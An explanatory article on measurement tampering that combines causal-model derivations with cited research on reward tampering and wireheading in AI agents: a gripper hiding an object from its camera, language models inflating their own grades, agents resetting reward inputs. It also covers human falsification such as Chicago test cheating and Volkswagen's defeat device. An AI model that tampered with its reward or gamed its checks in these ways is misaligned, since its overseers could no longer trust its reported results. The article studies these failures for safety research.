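# Tampering with measurements: proxies downstream of the goal and the incentive to move them

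## What is a measurement downstream of the goal?

Measurement tampering means interfering with the way a measurement depends on the thing it measures. A seller does this by winding back a car's odometer, which doesn't change how far the car has travelled. A child does it by holding a thermometer against a lamp to fake a fever and stay home from school. This matters in artificial intelligence because engineers train and judge AI systems largely by measurements such as sensor readings, test results and ratings from human reviewers. A system that becomes good at raising these numbers may do so without changing what they are supposed to measure.

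The *goal state*, G, is the feature of the world that the designer cares about. A *measurement*, M, is a recorded quantity that G at least partly causes and that people use to judge G. A *proxy* is any quantity that someone optimizes or rewards in place of the goal. Most proxies in this subject are measurements, but a proxy can also be something else, such as a cause of the goal.

### A diamond, a vault and a camera

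The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An owner wants to keep a diamond safe in a building full of sensors and motorised defences. The defences are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them while the owner watches the room through a camera.

A predictor takes the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage of this kind looks good, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches through many candidate sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage the second model scores highest.

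This procedure uses only the camera's picture of the diamond. People can follow some of the action sequences and check them directly, but many are too complicated. One of these might swap the diamond for a fake or alter the camera, and the footage would look just as good.

Here G is whether the diamond is in the vault, M is whether the camera shows a diamond, and the arrow from G to M stands for an ordinary physical process. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes how light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms and the camera picks it up, so the image stays the same from frame to frame. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the image still stays the same, but only because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and built an object that reflects light in nearly the same way.

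### Arrows, parents and descendants

A causal graph is a drawing in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The knob and the gas connection set the gas level, the gas level and the igniter set the flame, and the flame cooks any meat on the grill. The gas level is a *parent* of the flame because an arrow runs directly from it to the flame. The cooked meat is a *descendant* of the knob, or "downstream" of it, because the arrows lead from the knob to the gas level, then to the flame, then to the meat.

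Whether an arrow counts as direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. In the vault, one arrow from G to M is enough for many purposes. A more detailed diagram would show the light, the lens, the cable and the software between G and M, and someone could interfere with any of them.

Causal graphs also distinguish seeing a value from setting it. Suppose somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match. The flame no longer depends on the gas level or the igniter, which the encyclopedia describes as "breaking the arrows" that point into it. The meat will cook differently, but the knob stays where it was. Setting a variable from outside like this is called an *intervention*, and do(M=m) denotes an intervention that sets M to the value m.

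The difference also exists where no one does anything so crude. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, consider a job-training programme whose participants may have more schooling or motivation than other people, and so may do better at finding work with or without the programme. Learning that someone enrolled would then raise our estimate of their job prospects by more than enrolling them would improve those prospects. The gap is wider with the vault, because seeing a diamond on the screen is good evidence that the vault contains one, but putting a diamond on the screen has no effect on what the vault contains (the next section works through the calculation).

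### Where a proxy can stand

People pick a proxy because it varies along with the goal, and it can do so for quite different reasons.

A proxy may be a cause of the goal. Hours of practice are a proxy for skill at the piano, and someone who practises more will usually play better, at least until they are exhausted. A proxy may also be a sibling of the goal, meaning that the two share a cause. A falling barometer goes with a coming storm because low air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain. Some correlations are accidents. The number of pirates fell over the same two centuries in which the world grew warmer, but recruiting pirates would not cool the planet. Finally, a proxy may be downstream of the goal, meaning that the goal affects it, as what a pupil knows affects their exam mark.

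A proxy's causal position depends on the goal. Air pressure affects both the barometer and the storm, so the barometer is a sibling of the storm but a descendant of the pressure. For someone who cares about the pressure, it is a measurement in the full sense.

The more tightly G controls a downstream proxy M, the more one learns about G by reading M, which is why people build cameras and thermometers. But influence runs only from G to M, so changing a thermometer's reading does not cure a fever, however accurate the thermometer is. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz says that the thing one acts on should be upstream of the target and the measure should be downstream of it.

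People do not always know whether a proxy is upstream or downstream of the goal. Mateusz cites the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease. Researchers long suspected that the plaques helped cause the disease and developed drugs against them, but the plaques may be only a symptom, in which case removing them might not help the patient. Similarly, *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes software tests as "a symptom of good code, not a cause of it". A programmer who writes good tests has usually thought hard about the code, so tests and correctness go together, but a language model can write passing tests without that work.

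### Goodhart's law and its causal variety

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, later argued that the remark covers at least four different mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) described these more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. By their definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between the optimizer's intended goal and its proxy to collapse.

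The *regressional* effect needs only noise. If M equals G plus a random error, then picking the case with the highest M partly selects for a high error, so G will predictably be lower than M. In the *extremal* effect, selection pushes M into a range where its usual relationship to G fails, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. In the *causal* effect, someone's action changes the relationship itself. In the *adversarial* effect, an agent with different goals causes the relationship to break down.

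The regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone. An owner of a hundred vaults who keeps the ones with the best-looking footage is selecting. An owner who edits the footage is intervening, and only intervention produces the causal effect. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it further:

- **Shared cause.** Somebody acts on a common cause of the goal and the metric. In their example two tests correlate, a teacher drills the general test-taking skills that help with both, and the remaining correlation between the scores is likely to be weaker.
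- **Intermediary.** Somebody sets a variable that lies on the path from goal to metric. The metric can rise while the goal stays put. Altering the vault's camera is a case of this.
- **Metric manipulation.** Somebody sets the metric directly. A teacher who changes the grades adds nothing to what the pupils have learned.

The teacher in the last example is the person in charge. If the teacher is instead an employee whom the school rewards for high grades, Manheim and Garrabrant move the case to the adversarial heading and call it a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. An AI system that earns reward for M also belongs under that heading, although it uses a causal mechanism. This overlap is awkward, and *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. The causal mechanism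 is what matters for studying tampering, regardless of who triggers it.

Sources also disagree about whether a causal Goodhart effect requires a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant write that it requires neither uncertainty nor a misunderstanding of the relationships, since the action itself does the damage. But Manheim says in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that it is always a mistake of understanding, and Mateusz traces every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of the causal relationships. The second view fits someone who wants G and pushes on M by mistake, but not an agent whose only objective is M. Such an agent may understand the vault perfectly, which makes tampering easier.

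### Agents, rewards and reward functions

That agent is usually trained by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system, the *agent*, learns from numerical feedback how to choose actions. Each action changes the state of the agent's environment, and at each step the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The *reward function* is the rule that computes the reward from information about the state. The agent's *policy* is its way of choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards.

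Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks in it. The usual mathematics assumes that the designer can assign the right reward to every state, which Everitt and colleagues question. They distinguish the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the *observed* reward, which is the number the agent actually receives. The implemented reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, and it gets its input through sensors. If the vault's AI system earned one point for every hour in which the camera showed a diamond, those points would be another measurement downstream of the diamond, one step further from it than the camera's picture.

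### The measuring channel

The measuring channel is everything between the goal state and the recorded number. An agent or a burglar can interfere with it at any point.

The first is the scene in front of the lens. A glass copy on the pedestal or a photograph held before the camera can produce the same image. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) describes a real experiment in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it appeared to have grasped the object.

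The sensor comes next, and somebody can turn, cover, recalibrate or exploit it. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that stops driving once it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at the destination.

The signal then travels through cables, networks and computer memory to the reward function, and an intruder could replay yesterday's footage along the way. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studies a simple version of interference at this stage. Agents in a grid world had to find a key and unlock a door, and they earned extra reward for relieving simulated "needs" that grew over time. Some agents also had an action that set all the needs to zero, which changed the values the reward function read but not the function itself. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it, even though solving the task would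 have earned them more reward than any amount of resetting.

The scoring rule can also be changed. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Everitt and colleagues point out that a capable player could use this bug to maximize the score directly.

The last step in a measurement is often a person who watches the footage or reads the score and decides whether things are going well. People tire, and others can deceive or flatter them. Everitt and colleagues mention, without treating it as established, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to get more "likes". If the algorithms are meant to serve useful content, that would be tampering with the human part of the measurement.

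Where the interference happens affects how one might notice it. A photograph in front of the lens leaves every later part of the channel working as intended, so an engineer who inspects the cable and the code will find no fault. A changed scoring rule is easier to find by inspection, but it does more damage because it makes every sensor in the building irrelevant.

### Wireheading and reward hacking

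Two older terms overlap with tampering, and writers use them inconsistently. *Wireheading* goes back to experiments in 1954 in which James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in the brains of rats, which then stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. Everitt and colleagues note that the word sometimes has a narrow meaning, tampering with the program that computes the reward or with its output. Africa and Ting use it for any manipulation of the measurement process. Metoyer applies it to resetting needs, but acknowledges that in Everitt and colleagues' terms this changes the input to the reward function and not the function itself. Everitt and colleagues cite the same two earlier writers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, both for the narrow meaning and for problems like reward tampering in general, so older texts do not settle which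 meaning is correct.

*Reward hacking* is a wider term that covers every way of getting high reward without doing the intended task, and much of it involves no tampering. Some of Metoyer's agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again because each pick-up relieved a need. Metoyer calls this "farming". The reward function correctly registered real pick-ups, but the designer had wanted something else.

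Africa and Ting hold that a designer can address farming by writing a better reward function, but has to address tampering by keeping the channel out of the agent's control. They trained two small language models on several tasks, and in one condition they used each model's grade for its own answer as the reward. In that condition, the reward on summarization rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from an outside score, both were around 0.20. A more careful definition of a good summary would not have helped in the self-grading condition, because the reward did not depend on the summary's quality.

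The line between the two is less firm than this suggests. Everitt and colleagues say at one point that reward tampering excludes the "gaming" of a reward function, and at another that tampering with the function's input is one variety of gaming. The two papers also classify the gripper differently. Africa and Ting list it as reward hacking and not as wireheading. Under their formal definition, an action counts as manipulation only if it affects the observation by some route other than the state of the world, and the gripper's position is part of that state. Everitt and colleagues ask instead whether the agent has changed the relationship between the observation and the *task-relevant* features, here whether the gripper holds the object. By that test, the agent tampered. Their test is more useful for the vault, because a photograph in front of the lens is also part of the state of the room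 and the camera records it faithfully, so Africa and Ting's definition would not count it as manipulation.

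## Why does changing a measurement leave the goal untouched?

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, but not how. A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each variable, which computes its value from its parents in the graph and from a random disturbance standing for everything the graph omits. The vault needs only two equations:

G := U_G

M := f(G, U_M)

U_G covers the factors that determine whether the diamond is still there, such as the burglars' skill, and U_M covers faults in the camera. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so the equation cannot be rearranged as in ordinary algebra.

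Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, define the action do(X=x) as replacing the equation for X in such a model with X = x and leaving every other equation unchanged.

### The derivation

If the disturbances are independent of each other, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its parents. For the vault this is

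P(G, M) = P(G) × P(M | G).

The action do(M=m) deletes the equation for M, and the factor P(M | G) goes with it. M now equals m with certainty, so the only factor left is the one for G:

P(G | do(M=m)) = P(G).

Merely observing that M equals m deletes nothing. Bayes' rule then gives

P(G | M=m) = P(G) × P(M=m | G) / P(M=m).

The two answers agree only if the reading m is equally likely whatever the state of G, which would make the instrument useless for measuring G.

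The result doesn't depend on the disturbances being independent. Galles and Pearl prove that P(y | do(x)) = P(y) whenever no chain of arrows leads from X to Y, so the result still holds if a power cut can both open the vault and blank the screen. It also covers proxies that share a cause with the goal but don't affect it. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) applies the same equation to a barometer's needle.

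Even a perfect correlation between a measurement and a goal doesn't mean that changing the measurement will change the goal. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that observing X and setting X lead to different probabilities for Y when both copy the same hidden coin. If the coin lands on 1 with probability p, observing X=1 makes it certain that Y=1, while setting X=1 leaves the probability that Y=1 at p.

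### The vault in numbers

Suppose that half of all vaults still contain their diamond and that the camera is right 90% of the time, whether or not the diamond is there. Among 1,000 vaults, the screen shows a diamond for 450 of the 500 that contain one and for 50 of the 500 that are empty. So 450 of the 500 screens that show a diamond are correct, and P(G=1 | M=1) is 0.9.

Now suppose somebody feeds a picture of a diamond to all 1,000 screens. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. Every screen shows a diamond, but still only 500 vaults contain one, so P(G=1 | do(M=1)) is 0.5, the same as P(G=1).

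Acting on the goal, however, does change the measurements. If guards make sure that every vault keeps its diamond, 900 of the 1,000 screens will show a diamond.

These figures also show why a high correlation between proxy and target is a poor guide to what happens under optimization. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation in some reference population does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected target. Here the correlation is 0.8, yet perfect guarding puts a diamond on only 90% of the screens, because the camera still errs. Overwriting the picture puts one on every screen and saves no diamonds.

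### What happens to the correlation

Tampering seldom affects every case. Let t be the share of vaults in which somebody forces the screen to show a diamond, and suppose for now that they choose these vaults without regard to their contents. G and M then vary together only in the remaining share, 1 − t, so their covariance falls from 0.2 to 0.2(1 − t). The standard deviation of G stays at 0.5 and that of M becomes ½√(1 − t²). Dividing the covariance by both gives

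correlation = 0.8 × √((1 − t) / (1 + t)).

| Share tampered with (t) | Screens showing a diamond | Vaults containing one | Correlation of G and M | P(G=1 given M=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 50% | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.52 |

An owner who watches only the screens sees the second column, which looks like steady progress. To compute the correlation, the owner would have to open some vaults. At every t below 1, a vault with a blank screen still has a 10% chance of containing a diamond, because this tampering never produces a blank.

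An agent that knows what is in the vaults can do more damage with the same effort. Suppose it leaves the full vaults alone and makes the screen show a diamond for every empty one. It again tampers with half of all cases, but P(G=1 | M=1) is 0.47 instead of 0.63, and the correlation drops to −0.23. A diamond on the screen is now slight evidence that the vault is empty. A blank screen means the vault certainly holds a diamond, because blank screens only come from camera errors in full vaults.

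This is not strictly do(M=1), because the agent's interference depends on G. It replaces the factor P(M | G) with a different one instead of deleting it. But the new probabilities of M sum to one for each value of G, so summing over M still gives the original P(G), and half of the vaults contain diamonds whichever cases the agent chooses.

A falling correlation between goal and proxy does not by itself show that the goal is being met less well. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes this correlation as a basic check while somebody optimizes the proxy, but it also defines a "benign" case in which the correlation fades to zero while the goal still reaches its maximum. That analysis is about selecting cases with ever higher readings, and selecting by the readings of cameras nobody has tampered with does find vaults with diamonds in them. Under tampering, the loss of correlation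 means only that the screens no longer show whether the diamonds are there.

### A dog that pressed the barometer

An agent that learns by trial and error constantly intervenes, so one might expect it to discover the difference itself. Ashton (2021) built a small test of this in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*.

A simulated dog in Scotland has to decide whether to wear a coat on its walk. The weather on the walk matches the current air pressure nine times in ten. The dog can't sense the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right nine times in ten. The barometer has a button that makes it read "high" at the next step regardless of the pressure. A walk in the sun without a coat earns 8 points and a walk in the rain with one earns 4. The dog loses 8 points for wearing the wrong clothing and 1 point for each step it spends waiting indoors or pressing the button.

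In the first experiment, the pressure is high or low with equal probability at each step, so the numbers match those of the vault. After a genuine high reading, the pressure is high with probability 0.9, and going out without a coat earns 5.12 points on average. That average drops to zero after a button press, because the pressure is then high with probability only 0.5.

Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each. The first, DQN, is *off-policy*, meaning it stores past experiences and learns from them even if its policy has since changed. The second, A2C, is *on-policy* and learns only from what its current policy produces. In all ten runs, DQN learned to press the button whenever the barometer read low and then go out without a coat, earning 2.05 points on average. A2C learned in all ten runs to wait for the barometer to rise by itself, and earned 4.15. When Ashton let the algorithms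 see the pressure directly, neither relied on the button. In a second experiment, in which the pressure tended to persist from one step to the next, DQN again pressed the button and A2C again did not.

Ashton suspects that DQN failed because of its memory. Each stored experience contains the barometer reading but not the previous action, so the good walks that followed genuine high readings are mixed with the disappointing ones that followed a press. The memory then resembles the partly tampered vaults, where a good reading keeps some of its value on average although the forced ones have none. A2C's success surprised Ashton, since it had no better information than DQN. The tentative explanation is that A2C's current policy carries information about what the dog has just done.

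Ashton acknowledges that this is a toy problem, that the experiments did not use existing methods for dealing with hidden variables, and that showing the learner its earlier observations and actions might solve the problem. Ashton replies that real applications almost always have hidden variables, and that some effects last too long for a longer history to help. It is unknown whether A2C would do as well elsewhere, and testing two algorithms on their default settings can't show that on-policy learning is safe in general.

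Unlike an agent rewarded for the reading itself, the dog earns its points from the weather, so pressing the button is a mistake.

### Replacing the readout or replacing the process

Engineers face a related problem when a pressure sensor in a factory gives a strange reading. The gauge may be faulty and need recalibrating, or the plant itself may have changed, which may require urgent action. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) define this distinction causally in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*.

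Their model represents every quantity twice, once as the true value X\* and once as the readout X, which normally equals it. In a *measurement anomaly*, an outside value replaces the readout, which cuts the arrow from X\* to X. In a *mechanistic anomaly*, an outside value replaces X\* itself, which cuts the arrows from its causes. Readouts have no children in this model, so a measurement anomaly changes only the readout, while a mechanistic anomaly can spread to everything downstream of the true value. For example, stealing the diamond reduces the load on its pedestal, which a scale underneath shows, but editing the camera's picture leaves the load unchanged.

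Suhr and colleagues use this difference to tell the two apart, on the principle that one failure is a more likely explanation than several at once. In records of New York taxi trips, their method flagged a 9.4-mile trip recorded as taking a fifth of a minute, which is more than three times the speed of sound. The fare and the coordinates both fitted a very short trip, so the recorded distance was wrong. In two other trips, the $52 fare didn't match the time or distance, but the total charge was consistent with the fare. These rides were charged the flat rate for JFK airport, so a different rule had actually set the fare.

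The method has to check a readout against something else that the true value affects. Suhr and colleagues show that no amount of data can separate the two kinds of anomaly if a quantity affects only its own readout. Their model also draws false values at random, independently of everything else, whereas someone who tampers on purpose can choose a value that looks normal. The model also assumes that no recorded value feeds into a later process, as does the derivation at the start of this section.

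### When the measurement feeds back into the goal

People usually record a measurement to act on it, and their actions may affect the goal. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this point to the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, who in 1954 distinguished private predictions, which don't affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) represents public predictions with a graph that has an arrow from the prediction to the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a credit score that predicts a high risk of default can lead a bank to charge more interest, and the extra burden can cause the default.

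Dating the variables removes the apparent circularity between a borrower's finances and score. The borrower's finances today affect today's score, which affects their finances next year. Changing today's score leaves today's finances as they were, so P(G | do(M=m)) = P(G) holds when G is today's finances, but not when G is next year's.

*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models companies whose interest payments rise when a rating agency downgrades them. The same company can have more than one accurate rating, because a high rating keeps its interest low and makes default unlikely, while a low rating raises its interest and makes default more likely. In the paper's main numerical example, expected bankruptcy losses are about 10% of the company's assets under the lower ratings and close to zero under the higher ones. Unlike a flattering camera, a flattering rating can therefore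 improve what it measures.

The best-known case is the bank run. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) points out that Merton's bank was fictitious. A published rating that wrongly called a sound bank insolvent could in principle make it fail in the same way.

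Historical evidence suggests that this seldom happens to sound banks. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) collected newspaper reports of 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. The newspapers attributed 53 runs on national banks to misinformation or confusion. Only 11% of these ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. Across runs of all causes, the banks with the weakest finances failed 59% of the time. So M can affect G, but the size of the effect depends heavily on G itself.

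Tampering can also do harm when the owner acts on the measurement. Suppose the owner sends out a search party whenever a screen goes blank, and it recovers half of the diamonds it looks for. If nobody tampers with the cameras, the screens go blank for 450 of the 500 empty vaults, the searchers bring back 225 diamonds, and 725 vaults end up full. If somebody has forced a picture onto every screen, no one searches and only 500 vaults are full. The tampering doesn't remove any diamonds, but it prevents the recovery of 225.

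### When tampering has side effects or costs effort

The do-operator describes an idealized intervention that sets one variable without changing the processes that govern the others. Real tampering may have side effects. For example, a burglar who cuts a building's power to freeze the camera may also release the electric locks. In a graph, the burglar's action has one arrow to the measurement M and another to the goal G, so it can harm G even though M has no effect on G.

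Tampering also takes time and resources, which might otherwise have gone into the real task. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give a small model of this. One can read it as a company that hires programmers by a score. Study, E, raises skill, G, and skill raises the score, M. An applicant can study more or less, and can also push the score up directly. The cost of changing study by e and the score by m is

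½(ae² + 2cem + bm²), with ab − c² = 1.

The applicant gains one unit for each unit of score. The applicant does best by changing study by −c and the score by a, so average skill also changes by −c.

The effect on skill depends on the sign of c. If a and b are both 1.25 and c is 0.75, studying and faking compete, perhaps for the same hours, and the applicant's skill falls by 0.75. If c is −0.75 instead, each makes the other easier, and skill rises by 0.75. If c is zero, the applicant raises the score without changing skill, which is the case the do-operator describes.

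A reward for a downstream measurement can therefore improve the goal, although the measurement has no influence on it. Unlike setting M directly, a reward gives people a reason to raise M, and the easiest way to do so may include real work. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) gives the condition that rules this out, which is that nothing people can change is a cause of the goal, including any cause the goal shares with the measurement. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a score that reliably leads to improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal graph. For example, a company that rewards contributions to open-source software would need to know whether contributing makes people better programmers or whether better programmers contribute more.

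## What happens when people can falsify the numbers they are judged by?

Many people at work face the same choice as a job applicant who can either study or push up the score directly. Teachers can help their pupils learn more or alter their answer sheets, and police officers can solve burglaries or leave them unrecorded. In the mid-1970s, while reviewing how governments evaluate their social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what people now call Campbell's law. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" the indicator will face, and the more it will distort the activity it monitors.

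Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs and money, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until recently. Some police departments under pressure to solve more crimes did not record complaints until they had solved them. In Texarkana, private contractors paid according to pupils' test gains taught the pupils the answers to final test questions.

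Campbell's law covers both false records and misdirected work. A Soviet nail factory with a target set by weight made its largest nails, and one with a target set by number made its smallest. Their records were accurate, even if the nails were useless. Only falsifying records, as a police officer does by leaving out a burglary, is tampering with a measurement.

Falsification is hard to study because the falsifier hides the true numbers, which a researcher would need for comparison. Since Campbell wrote, economists have found several cases in which they could recover those numbers, or something close to them, by other means.

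### Answer sheets in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by teachers and school administrators in Chicago's public schools between 1993 and 2000, using every pupil's answer to every question in an annual multiple-choice test. An adult who changes pupils' wrong answers to right ones tends to leave two traces. The class's scores jump and then stall or fall the next year, since the pupils have learned nothing extra. The answer sheets also contain unusual patterns, such as the same block of answers from many pupils, or correct answers to hard questions from pupils who missed easy ones.

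In most classrooms, odd answers and sudden score jumps were largely unrelated. Among the classrooms with the oddest answers, however, sudden jumps were far more common than the rest of the data predicted. From this excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method caught fewer than 60% of the cases when they tested it by correcting six answers for half of a class themselves.

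In spring 2002 the school district let them retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the annual test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table gives the average gain since the previous spring, in the test's standard score units.

| Classrooms | Reading, annual test | Reading, retest | Maths, annual test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and odd answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
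| Odd answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | – | 16.9 | – |

Pupils in the first group had learned about as much as other pupils in Chicago, so the cheating had raised their scores without changing how much they learned. Pupils in the second group had learned only about half as much as usual, and the false answers had hidden this. The third group's results show that large gains don't disappear merely because pupils are tested again.

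### Pollution readings in China

China's local environmental bureaus used to collect air pollution readings and pass them to the central government, which did not validate them. Local officials' promotion depended partly on meeting official targets, so they had a reason to leave out the worst hours or write down lower numbers. From 2012 the government automated the system. Stations sent their readings to the central government in real time, and software flagged any that were inconsistent with those from nearby stations.

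*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. It concentrated on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the equipment and method for measuring it stayed the same. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre at the switch, about 35% of the average level afterwards. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly become worse and the earlier reports had been too low.

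The jump varied widely between cities. Of the 74 cities with enough data for separate estimates, 33 showed a statistically significant increase, and under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Officials also seem to have falsified mainly PM10, the pollutant that determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% at the switch, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly.

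Automated monitoring may have helped people protect themselves from pollution, though it did not immediately make the air cleaner. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled, and searches for air filters rose by 17–20%. Greenstone and colleagues can't say how much of this increase came from the corrected numbers, because the government publicized pollution more at the same time.

An automatic monitor does not prevent false readings if the polluter operates it. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, studied coal plants that had to run monitors in their own chimneys and upload the readings every hour. In July 2014 the limit on sulphur dioxide fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most regions, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous ones. Where the limit was 200, the chimney monitors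 showed a fall of 32.5% and satellites showed a fall of 20.8%. Where it was 50, the monitors showed a fall of 51%, but satellites showed almost none.

Plants under the strict limit may have falsified their readings, but this evidence is weaker than the jump in PM10. The comparison rests on 35 relatively isolated plants, and a satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources nearby. If the plants did cheat, they didn't hide every violation, because after the deadline their own monitors still showed them over the strict limit about half of the time.

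### Economic growth and night lights

National governments report their own economic growth, often with nobody above them to check it. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared these reports with the light satellites record at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows and is very hard to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%, so a true growth rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. The study covered 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute.

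This comparison is less direct than a retest because no one knows the true growth rates. Light is also only a measurement downstream of the economy, and its relation to growth might differ between political systems for reasons other than falsification. An earlier draft of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) found that differences in economic structure, urbanization and electrification did not explain the gap. The gap was also larger in years of low growth and before elections, which would be hard to explain without falsification. The comparison does not show whether false figures made real growth better or worse.

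### A car that recognized its test

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by changing how its cars ran during them, without altering the readings. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that used signals such as steering wheel position and speed to recognize an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

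The laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly. But the goal was low emissions on the road, and because of the software, emissions in the laboratory no longer indicated emissions on the road. Similarly, the vault's guards could keep the diamond somewhere else and bring it back whenever the camera was on.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagens exceeded the limit by a factor of 5 to 35.

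### Two experiments that changed the channel

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, which they published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Under the existing arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates. When independent staff measured the same pollution, they found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

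For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent staff repeat some of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly through cuts by the worst polluters. The new rules therefore changed actual pollution as well as the reports, presumably because a plant could no longer rely on a false report and had to fear the regulator. Because the same plants received all these changes, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

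Duflo, Rema Hanna and Ryan tried something similar with teachers in rural Rajasthan and reported the results in *Incentives Work* (2012). Each school had one teacher, and teachers were often absent. The charity that ran the 113 schools gave about half of them a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the teacher's pay depended on the number of days with valid photographs.

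The researchers measured attendance separately, through unannounced visits. Teachers were absent 21% of the time in the schools with cameras and 42% of the time in the others. Pupils' test scores also rose by 0.17 standard deviations after a year, so teachers apparently taught more, rather than just posing for the two photographs. The cameras were introduced together with the new pay scheme, and based on their model, the researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the pay. The cameras helped by giving the charity an attendance record it could safely base pay on.

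### When do people falsify?

A measure can stay informative after it becomes a target, although people often reduce Campbell's and Goodhart's observations to the slogan that it can't. In the Rajasthan experiment, teachers' pay depended directly on the photographs, and the photographs stayed informative. In Chicago, most classrooms showed no sign of serious cheating, and honest gains held up on the retest.

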